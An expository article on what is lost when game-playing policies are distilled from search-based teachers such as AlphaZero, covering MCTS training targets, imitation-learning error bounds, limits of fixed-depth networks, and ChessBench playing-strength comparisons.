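# What is lost when a policy is distilled from a search-based teacher

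## How a policy is distilled from search

Distillation, in machine learning, means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually done because the teacher is large or slow, and a good student gives similar answers with far less computation. Game-playing programs are the cleanest case, because the teacher is slow for a visible reason: it searches through possible continuations. An experimenter can switch the search off and see how the program plays without it. Language models that write out long reasoning before they answer raise the same problem, though less cleanly. In both settings, the practical question is how far the student can replace the teacher, and in which situations it cannot.

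A policy gives a probability to each available action in a situation, such as each legal move in a chess position. A value estimate predicts how a position will turn out, here on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, computes both with a single neural network. The network takes a position s and outputs a list of move probabilities p and a value v. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly extends promising lines of play and averages the value estimates it finds there. Playing the network's most probable move without searching is called no-search play. The network alone is the student, and it is also part of the teacher, which combines the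 network with search.

### One training cycle

The search builds a tree with the current position at its root. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program stores the prior P(s,a), which is the network's probability for that move; the visit count N(s,a), which is the number of times the search has passed through it; and Q(s,a), the mean of the value estimates found beyond it. Each simulation walks down from the root, taking at every step the move with the highest total of

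Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s together. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses 1.5. Q draws the search towards moves that have turned out well so far. The remaining term starts in proportion to the prior and shrinks as a move collects visits, so a move with a high prior gets early attention, while the claim of a neglected move grows slowly as the total rises.

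The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, and the program passes the value back up the path, reversing its sign at each level because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all values passed back through it. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas the minimax rule of traditional chess engines carries the largest error up to the root.

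After a fixed number of simulations, 800 in AlphaZero's training, the program turns the visits at the root into a probability distribution:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. At a temperature τ of 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits, and as τ approaches 0 all the probability goes to the most visited move. The program draws its move from π, plays both sides of the game to the end, and records the result z as +1, 0 or −1. Each position then yields one training example (s, π, z), and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

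l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error of the value estimate. The sum is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's, which is smallest when p equals π. The last term discourages large weights. The updated network then guides the next round of searches. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games this way.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced the loop with AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), two months before AlphaZero. They treat search as a step of policy improvement, since π usually selects much stronger moves than p. In Go, search added about 2,000 rating points to the finished program. They treat training as a projection of the improved policy back onto the functions that the network can represent, and anything lost in distillation is lost in this projection. The training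 loss also allows the network's two outputs to contradict each other. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues found noughts-and-crosses positions in which p picked the winning move while v predicted a defeat, in a program that played perfectly with search on.

### A worked example

Braun describes a typical case in which the network gives most of its probability to a move that wins a pawn, and the search then finds a dangerous reply. As an invented example, suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and that c is 1.5. Move A wins the pawn and is first evaluated at +0.2, but every later visit finds the dangerous reply and returns −0.4. Move B returns +0.4 each time, and move C returns 0. Unvisited moves have a Q of 0, and √N(s) counts as 1 at the start.

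On the first simulation the three totals are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.15, so the search takes A. On the second, A leads again, by 0.65 to 0.45 for B, but now the value that comes back is −0.4 and A's mean drops to −0.1. On the third, A's total is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.41 / 3 = 0.32, while B, still unvisited, stands at 0.45 × 1.41 = 0.64. The search switches to B and mostly stays there. A's high prior buys it further visits at simulations 7, 13 and 20, each of which lowers its mean, and C gets a single visit at simulation 15. After twenty simulations the root looks like this:

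| Move | Prior p | Visits | Mean value Q | Target π (τ = 1) | Change asked of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | −0.28 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 14 | +0.40 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With the old priors, the cross-entropy is 1.09 (in natural logarithms). Its minimum is 0.75, which the network would reach by reproducing the target exactly. If the network had valued the position at +0.3 and the game ended in a win, the value error would add (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the loss.

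The training example contains the position, three probabilities and a result, but not the reply that refutes A. To fit the target, the network has to get from the board to "0.25 for A" in one pass. It can use any features of the position that predict this probability, even if they are unrelated to the reply.

A harsher target would be the chosen move alone, here 0, 1 and 0. Anthony, Tian and Barber compared the two targets in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), using Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. The two networks' rates of matching the search's choice differed by less than one percentage point, but the network trained on visit distributions was 50 rating points stronger, give or take 13. Their explanation is that a distribution penalises the network only lightly for confusing two nearly equal moves, so the network can be more accurate on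 decisions that matter.

The search that produces the targets is also much shallower than the one that plays matches. AlphaZero trained on 800 simulations per move, with random noise added to the priors at the root so that the search would try unlikely moves. In its chess matches it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or some 4.8 million per move. Braun's program trained on searches of 300 to 800 visits and played test games with up to 100,000. The gap between the bare network and the match program therefore has two causes. The network imitates the training search imperfectly, and the match program benefits from a much larger search, thousands of times larger in AlphaZero's case, which no training target contained.

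### Origins

Researchers were training networks on the output of a search before 2017. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2014 project on Atari games whose network played well below the level of the search it imitated, even with 800,000 examples. Their own network did better. They first trained it on 100,000 positions from a plain search. Then they had it play games itself and used the search to choose the right move in 300,000 positions from those games, a procedure now called on-policy distillation. This added 120 rating points, and the network without any search won 87 of 162 games against its teacher. The teacher was a modest search that judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

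Anthony and colleagues then put the student back into the search, a method they called Expert Iteration. The network (the "apprentice") guides the tree search (the "expert"), the stronger search supplies new training targets, and the cycle repeats. Guided by the best apprentice, the search won 97% of games against the plain search. In their account, progress depends on how far the improved expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that gap the next apprentice closes. DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm, called AlphaGo Zero, and Anthony and colleagues estimate that its training used roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

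### Four arrangements

Research on what distillation loses draws on four arrangements that are easy to run together.

One example of a distilled policy is the AlphaZero network with its search switched off. The network was trained to guide a search and evaluate the positions the search reached, not to play alone. "Switched off" can mean either that the program plays the move with the highest policy probability, or that it evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the best, which takes about thirty evaluations in chess.

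Another kind of student is a separate network trained on an existing engine's labels. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in positions from ten million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This gave 15.3 billion labels, and networks of up to 270 million parameters learned to predict the scores. The student never improves the teacher or affects which positions it learns from. A network trained on another program's play can still be used in a search. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trained networks on 200,000 games by another program and used them to guide a new tree search.

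When the teacher is a language model, its slow process is a reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In trace distillation, the student learns from both the traces and the answers, and it also reasons in text when used. In answer-only distillation, the student learns from the final answers alone and replies without written reasoning.

Amortization means doing computation once, in training, so that each later decision needs little, and the term fits some of these arrangements better than others. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) calls a model fully amortized if it maps a problem straight to a solution without using the objective, and semi-amortized if it still uses the objective, typically step by step. Amos writes about continuous optimization problems, so the terms apply to board games and text only by analogy. In that sense, AlphaZero without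 search, the engine-trained network and the answer-only language model are fully amortized, while AlphaZero with search is closer to semi-amortized. A model trained on reasoning traces is not strictly amortized, because it must still reason through each question, although training has spared it from having to discover how to reason. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is an exception when its five best moves all score above 99%. Their program then plays Stockfish's choice, because the network alone tends to play aimlessly in won positions.

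### Agreement, average performance and worst case

How often a student makes the teacher's choice, how well it does on average, and how badly it can fail are separate measurements. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, calls the first fidelity and the second generalization. It finds that a student's predictions can differ widely from the teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them.

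In chess, a student's agreement with its teacher is a poor guide to its performance. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks trained on Stockfish's choices and evaluations. The network trained to predict Stockfish's best move agreed with Stockfish in 56.7% of test positions and solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, where every move of the solution had to be right. The network trained to evaluate positions agreed only slightly more often, in 58.5% of positions, but solved 77.5% of the puzzles. Evidence from outside chess is mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets the gain from distillation rises with agreement, although agreement never reaches 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between agreement and the student's performance, and a negative one on two sets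 of arithmetic problems.

Elo is the usual unit for average performance in games. On this scale, a lead of d points means an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The best program of Lan and colleagues beat its benchmark by 527 points, which corresponds to 95.4%. (The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers print the formula with e instead of 10, but the 75% that Silver and colleagues give for 200 points fits only base 10.) Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so figures from different experiments are not on a single scale. For example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues earned 2,895 on Lichess against humans and 2,299 against other programs.

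Neither agreement nor Elo limits how much damage rare mistakes can do. Suppose a student departs from its teacher in one position out of a hundred, and every departure loses the game. Agreement is 99%, but if the departures fall at random, about a third of forty-move games contain at least one. An opponent who knows how to reach such a position wins every time. Go programs have weaknesses of this kind even when they use search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on the program KataGo that, according to Grupen and colleagues, rely on simple moves that amateur players easily counter.

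## Why theory expects the student to differ from the teacher

Theory gives four reasons to expect the student to differ from the teacher. Training minimizes average loss, so rare positions carry little weight. A mistake early in a game can lead to positions unlike any in the training data. One pass through a network allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Finally, the student is trained to match the search's output, which is not exactly what a player without search should do. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

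### Rare positions carry little weight

The cross-entropy loss is an average over the training positions, so each kind of position counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose that one position in a million is of a kind that has a single good move. The teacher gives that move 93% and another move 7%, while the student gives them 5% and 95%. The student's cross-entropy in that position is

−0.93 × ln 0.05 − 0.07 × ln 0.95 = 2.79 nats

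An error that adds about 2.8 nats to the loss at one position (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms) adds only about 2.8 millionths of a nat to the average loss over a million positions. Yet if the student always picks its most probable move, it gets that position wrong every time.

Cross-entropy has two parts, as Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a study of chess networks that play without search. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the target and is zero when they match. The other is the target's entropy, which no student can reduce. Here the divergence is 2.54 nats and the entropy is 0.25 nats.

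A harmless error in a common position can add just as much to the average loss. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two equally good moves in a position that occurs once in a thousand, and the student gives them 53.5% and 46.5%. This error also adds about 2.5 millionths of a nat, so correcting it lowers the average loss by as much as correcting the error that may lose the game.

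The logarithm offers some protection, because the penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's move approaches zero, but it grows slowly. If the student gave the right move one chance in a billion instead of 5%, the contribution to the loss would rise only from 2.8 millionths to about 19 millionths. Training with this loss therefore favors keeping a good move among the student's candidates, with no special reward for ranking it first. Miłosz and colleagues observed a matching pattern in a network trained on visit counts by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. When the network failed a puzzle, its second choice was the solution in 71% of cases.

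A low average loss also places only a loose limit on such errors. With an average divergence of 0.01 nats, up to about one position in 250 could have a divergence of 2.54 nats if the student matches the teacher perfectly everywhere else.

All this assumes that something prevents the student from matching the teacher exactly, such as too few parameters, too little data or too little training. Without such a constraint, minimizing the loss would make the student agree with the teacher on every position in the data, however rare. Even rare kinds of position can appear many times in a large dataset. The 15.3 billion labels of Ruoss and colleagues cover about 500 million positions, at about thirty legal moves each, so a kind that occurs once in a million positions would appear about 500 times. The student would have these examples to learn from, but they would have little effect on the overall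 loss.

### Errors compound over a sequence of decisions

A student that learns from the teacher's games practises on positions that the teacher reached. When it plays, its own moves determine what comes next. Ross and Bagnell worked out the worst case in 2010, for any task in which a learner imitates an expert. Let ε be the probability that the student departs from the teacher in a position from the teacher's games, let T be the number of decisions, and let each decision cost at most 1. The student's expected total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most

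T² × ε

If the student errs with probability ε per step on the states the teacher visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps is at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the student can first depart from the teacher at any of the T steps, and may then spend up to T further steps in unfamiliar states, where ε does not limit its error rate. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 expected mistakes if errors did not lead to more errors.

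Ten is an upper bound, but the actual number of mistakes can be within a factor of about two of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the previous one, and an error persists until a second error cancels it. The expected number of mistakes is then T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, or 4.7 for the same ε and T.

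Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), changes where the training positions come from:

1. Train a student on the teacher's own decisions.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new student, and repeat.

At the end, the experimenter keeps the student that does best on validation data. One of the original tests, in *Super Mario Bros.*, used a planning program as the teacher. Anthony and colleagues' on-policy distillation follows the same idea, with a search as the teacher.

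The improved bound is u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here ε is how often the student departs from the teacher in the situations the student reaches, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares hybrid players that follow the student for the first t steps and the teacher for the rest. Handing over one step later matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then adds a loss of at most u. Summing these differences over T steps gives the bound. If u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1. But if one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger therefore helps most where the teacher could have recovered from the student's mistakes. It also needs a student that can imitate the teacher well in the situations that weaker play produces.

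Board games differ from this setting because only the final result counts. A student and a deterministic teacher play identically until the student first departs from the teacher's choice. If the student departs in 0.1% of the teacher's positions, the chance of any departure in 100 moves is at most 10%. Even if every departure turned a win into a loss, the expected score would fall by at most 0.1, where a win scores 1. The quadratic bound is too pessimistic here, but a drop of 0.1 is still large for a student that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time. Against an equal opponent, a fall from 50% to 40% is equivalent to about 70 Elo points. The calculation assumes that the opponent plays as in the teacher's games and does not look for the student's mistakes.

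#### What the logarithmic loss changes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent penalty for long sequences came from how earlier analyses measured errors. "Behavior cloning" means training on a fixed set of the teacher's games, with no further questions to the teacher. Let R be the range of the total payoff, |Π| the number of different policies that the student could represent, and n the number of games. The older bound on the student's expected shortfall was proportional to

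R × T × log(|Π|/δ) / n

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a student that minimizes the logarithmic loss, the same one that language models use, Foster and colleagues proved a limit of

8 × R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length T no longer appears. If payoffs are received at every step, R grows with T, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to T but no longer to T².

The proof treats a whole game as one unit. It uses the probability that student and teacher disagree at least once in a game. This probability is the same on the teacher's games as on the student's, because the two sets of games are alike up to the first disagreement. Minimizing the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the probability of entire games, and with enough games this makes any disagreement unlikely. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no on-policy method can do better in general.

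The theorem depends on demanding conditions: the teacher must not randomize, the student must use the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters must reproduce the teacher exactly. If the teacher does randomize, as AlphaZero does in its training games, the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. Counting every setting of 270 million 16-bit parameters as a separate policy gives a log|Π| of about 3 billion, and the bound would then guarantee nothing with fewer than about 24 billion games. Finer ways of counting policies would lower that impractical figure, but the theorem is mainly useful for showing how errors grow.

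Experiments by Foster and colleagues support the prediction but also show its limits. The student's shortfall did not grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game *BeamRider*, but it did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences required a more complex teacher, as measured by a proxy, so the shortfall grew because the student had more to represent. Long forced lines in chess may resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since a longer line can require more calculation.

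#### When the student cannot represent the teacher

The dependence on length returns if no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) studies this case, using the squared Hellinger distance between the policies' distributions over sequences. This distance is zero when both policies give every sequence the same probability. If the best available student is at distance d from the teacher, training with the logarithmic loss can select a student at a distance proportional to T × d, where T is the sequence length, even with unlimited data. With d = 0.001 and T = 100, the selected student could be at a distance of around 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

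Changing the loss only partly helps. If the teacher's probabilities are available, as they usually are in distillation, mixing some of them into the student's during training keeps the loss finite when the student gives zero probability to one of the teacher's moves. But Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that sums separate losses for each step can still increase the error by a factor proportional to T. Another estimator avoids this by comparing candidate students with one another on whole sequences, but it is impractical for large models because it requires solving a min-max problem over products of T probability ratios.

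This is a worst-case result that rests on a delicate example, in which the best student is at a distance of only 2^(−T) from the teacher. The selected student may therefore still be very close to the teacher in absolute terms. Foster and colleagues showed that the factor of T does not appear when distance is measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter. The theory suggests that if a student is too limited to copy its teacher, more games from that teacher may not remove the errors that accumulate over a long sequence.

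### One pass allows a fixed number of steps

A student may be unable to copy a search-based teacher because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the position is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A search can do more sequential computation by running more evaluations. If a network has 40 layers and a search runs it 800 times in sequence, the search passes through 32,000 layers, and each evaluation can depend on the results of earlier ones.

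Complexity theory makes this precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models and the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that take majority votes. These include multiplying and sorting numbers, but probably not tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles, although that exclusion rests on a conjecture. Similar reasoning applies to other networks of fixed depth, including AlphaZero's.

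Writing out intermediate steps removes much of the restriction. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle only has to handle one shuffle at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that transformers gain little if the number of written steps is logarithmic in the input length, but with a polynomial number they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates.

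A student of a reasoning language model keeps the ability to compute in many successive steps if it is trained on the teacher's traces, but loses it if it is trained only on the answers. These theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could compute, and training may not find that setting.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position is EXPTIME-complete when the game is generalized to n × n boards. Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go with the basic ko rule, which forbids immediate repetition. An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Some of those problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time method can judge every position correctly in either game on boards of every size.

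A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve generalized chess, and neither can a transformer that writes a polynomial number of reasoning steps or a tree search with a polynomial number of simulations. The hardness of generalized chess therefore does not separate the student from the teacher, since both must fail somewhere. The results on depth do bear on the difference between them, but that argument depends on conjectures about which problems constant-depth circuits cannot solve.

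All of these results apply to boards or inputs of growing size, so they don't rule out anything on a fixed board. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, roughly 10⁴⁴ by common estimates, so a large enough table or a wide enough network of fixed depth could store the best move for each, although nobody could build either one. The practical question is how much calculation a network of realistic size can do in its layers, and only experiments can answer it.

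### Visit counts are an imperfect target

A student that reproduced the search's probabilities exactly might still play worse than a network of its size could. Miłosz and colleagues call visit counts a "noisy proxy" for the move that gives the best chance of winning without search. They also point out that the training games come from a player that searches, so the positions in them don't match those the student reaches when it plays without search.

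The best move can depend on who is playing. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but only if the player finds ten accurate moves afterwards. The teacher searches again before each move and finds them all. The student finds each with a probability of 95%, so it completes the sequence 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and otherwise loses. If a quiet alternative gives the student an expected score of 75%, the student should play that instead, although the teacher is right to sacrifice. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct for this mismatch by training the Leela network further on games that it played against itself without search. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Either the mismatch has little effect on playing strength or a short period of extra training removes little of it.

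#### What the counts represent

Visit counts are also a compromise between the search's findings and the network's earlier opinion. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found an exact description of this compromise. Let q(a) be the search's mean value for move a, N the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves, with the prior p and the constant c as before. AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves in the tree keeps the visit distribution close to the distribution y that maximizes

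Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(p, y), where λ = c × √N / (|A| + N)

The sum rewards moves with high values, and the KL term penalises departures from the prior. The solution is y(a) = λ × p(a) / (α − q(a)), where α is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. As the search grows, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the values influence the solution more and the prior influences it less.

In the earlier worked example, with three moves and twenty simulations, λ is 0.29 and the formula gives 0.22, 0.73 and 0.06 for moves A, B and C, close to the visit shares of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the search had continued to 800 simulations, A would still have about 4% of the visits because its prior was 0.60, even though the opponent has a reply that refutes it. The student would be trained to copy that 4% as well.

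Grill and colleagues identify three weaknesses of visit counts as a target:

- **Counts lag behind values.** Suppose that a search of 800 simulations discovers a strong new move after 700 and spends the rest on it. The target gives that move only 12.5%, although its value may already be clearly the highest.
- **Counts are coarse.** Five simulations can express probabilities only in steps of 20%.
- **Moves without visits teach nothing new.** In the worked example's setting, with a best value of +0.4 and unvisited moves scored at 0, a search of 800 simulations never tries a move whose prior is below about 1%. At a prior of 0.1%, the first visit would come after some 70,000 simulations.

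Because the student's network guides the search, its errors can persist through training. If the network gives a winning move almost no probability, the search may never examine it, and the new training target then repeats the error. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root, which makes the search more likely to try such a move but does not guarantee that it will.

The other weaknesses matter less in larger searches. Grill and colleagues compared visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the exact solution performed much better at five simulations per move, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. The two methods performed similarly from about 24 simulations, and at 50, changing only the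 target made no noticeable difference. Coarse counts were therefore probably a minor problem for AlphaZero's 800-simulation searches in chess.

#### Errors in the teacher's own judgement

A larger search does not remove every error, because its values come from the network. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a new policy as a decision based on uncertain estimates. Its method discounts a move's estimated advantage more heavily when the estimate is less reliable. An estimate counts for half when the variance of its error equals the variance expected of true advantages. The method improved combined results across several learning programs, including an AlphaZero variant on chess and 9 × 9 Go, which suggests that standard targets do not fully use what a search finds.

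A student that imitates its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's remaining errors. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) compares a student's error against the truth with its error against the teacher. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the difference between these two errors equals the teacher's own error. Otherwise, the difference also depends on how the student's deviations from the teacher relate to the teacher's mistakes. A deviation can happen to correct a mistake, so a less faithful student can be more accurate.

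Random errors in the teacher's decisions do more harm over longer sequences. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) considers a good teacher whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. The student sees only the noisy actions but is meant to perform as well as the teacher would without noise. Learning from a fixed set of these T-step sequences then requires a number of examples proportional to (1 − η)^(−(T+2)). For 100 steps, this factor is about 3 if η is 1%, 190 if it is 5%, and 8 billion if it is 20%. Intuitively, the factor grows so quickly because few sequences stay on the clean teacher's path to the end.

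If the student can instead ask the noisy teacher about situations the student itself reaches, and the form of the noise is known, the requirement grows only with the square of T. Foster and colleagues had found no general advantage in such questions when the teacher is noiseless. The noise model is one explanation for why on-policy distillation often works better for language models in practice. It fits AlphaZero less closely, because AlphaZero's targets are full probability distributions rather than single noisy moves.

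### The amortization gap

Even with a perfect target, one network has to produce the answers for all positions from a single set of parameters. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the cost of this kind of sharing in image models. A variational autoencoder represents each image by a probability distribution over short codes, and an encoder network predicts that distribution in one pass. The prediction falls short of the ideal in two ways:

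- The **approximation gap** is the shortfall of the best distribution of the permitted type, such as a simple bell curve, for a particular image.
- The **amortization gap** is the additional shortfall that comes from using the encoder's prediction instead of finding the best permitted distribution for that image separately.

| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
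| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

These figures, for the simple bell-curve type, are from training images. The amortization gap was the larger of the two on the harder datasets.

A policy network can output any probabilities for the legal moves in a given position, so it has no equivalent of the approximation gap. The equivalent of the amortization gap is the KL divergence between the search's target and the network's output. Running the search again closes this gap one position at a time, just as Cremer and colleagues closed the amortization gap by optimizing separately for each image.

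The amortization gap is not the same thing as a limit on the student's capacity, though it includes one. Averaged over positions, it splits as follows:

average gap = smallest average gap that any parameters could achieve + excess of the trained parameters

The first term is the network's capacity limit. The second comes from limited data, incomplete training or overfitting. A network can usually fit any single position if it has nothing else to learn, so its failure on one position does not show which term is responsible. Enlarging the network is a partial test. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that capacity was part of the cause. In a separate comparison on images outside the training set, a larger encoder overfitted and predicted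 less well than a smaller encoder with a more flexible type of distribution.

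## Playing strength with the search switched off

In 2017, search added about 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, which means that the network alone would win, on average, about one game in 100,000 against the full program. Lan and colleagues took the figure as a hint that better network training could not easily replace search. Later experiments in chess found gaps of roughly 400 to 700 points. These gaps are smaller partly because the searches were short and because strong chess programs often draw, which keeps their ratings closer together.

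### ChessBench

The fullest comparison is ChessBench, the dataset and tests that Ruoss and colleagues built for their Stockfish-trained students, which have 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score. In a tournament, each pair of programs played 400 games from standard openings. Each program also attempted 10,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, and only 1.33% of their starting positions appear in the training data.

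| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | Each legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | Each legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Student, 9 million parameters | Each legal move | 2,025 | 88.9% |
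| Student, 136 million | Each legal move | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million | Each legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (teacher) | Full | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Full | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The largest student is 412 Elo points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of 8.5% against the teacher. It fails 4.6% of the puzzles, while the teacher fails 0.2%. The teacher is itself weaker than Stockfish could be, because labeling every legal move meant spending 50 milliseconds on each one, even the bad ones. When Stockfish can divide about the same total time freely among the moves, it plays 224 Elo points better.

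AlphaZero and Leela allow a cleaner comparison because the network and its inputs stay the same and only the search changes. Searching with 400 simulations per move adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. AlphaZero used twice as many simulations in training, so a longer search would widen both gaps. Evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best evaluation recovers 31% of AlphaZero's gap and 22% of Leela's, so most of the benefit comes from looking more than one move ahead.

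The time saved can be modest. On the same type of chip, the 270-million-parameter student took 57 milliseconds per move on average, while Leela with 400 simulations took 116 and was 559 Elo points stronger. Leela's policy network alone took 4 milliseconds and played about as well as the student.

### Humans and bots

Playing only humans on Lichess, the largest student earned a blitz rating of 2,895 over 174 games, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against opponents who were almost all bots, it earned 2,299 over 228 games. They used the 2,299 rating to set the scale of their tournament, so the identical number in the table does not independently confirm it. They suggest three reasons for the 596-point difference between the two Lichess ratings.

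Humans tend to resign lost games, while bots play on, so the student can still spoil its win. The program's fallback to Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions should limit this effect.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that few humans on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. This probably explains much of the difference. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated only 2,940 against bots, although it is far stronger than any human and the best humans are rated around 3,000. A given rating against bots must therefore represent much stronger play than the same rating against humans.

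The third suggestion is that the student makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably than humans do. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game it took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. In another, it gave up a rook for a knight because it evaluated the resulting position as better for its own side, while Stockfish evaluated it as worse. One move later, the student's evaluation had changed to match Stockfish's. A short search would have reached that later position before the student chose its move.

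The masters described a type of error but not how often it occurs. The student is also the only program with a rating in both pools, so there is no way to divide the 596 points among the three causes. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because none has played at the slow time controls needed to test the claim.

### Missing history, coarse labels and missing search

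Some of the student's failures have simpler causes than the lack of search. A game of chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the student's only input is the current position, so it has no record of earlier ones. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that scores a move at 50% if it would complete a repetition. The student still cannot avoid lines in which its opponent can force a repetition, because that would require both a record of the game and some look-ahead.

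Missing history cannot explain the gaps for AlphaZero and Leela, because both receive the earlier moves with or without search and still lose more than 500 points when the search is off.

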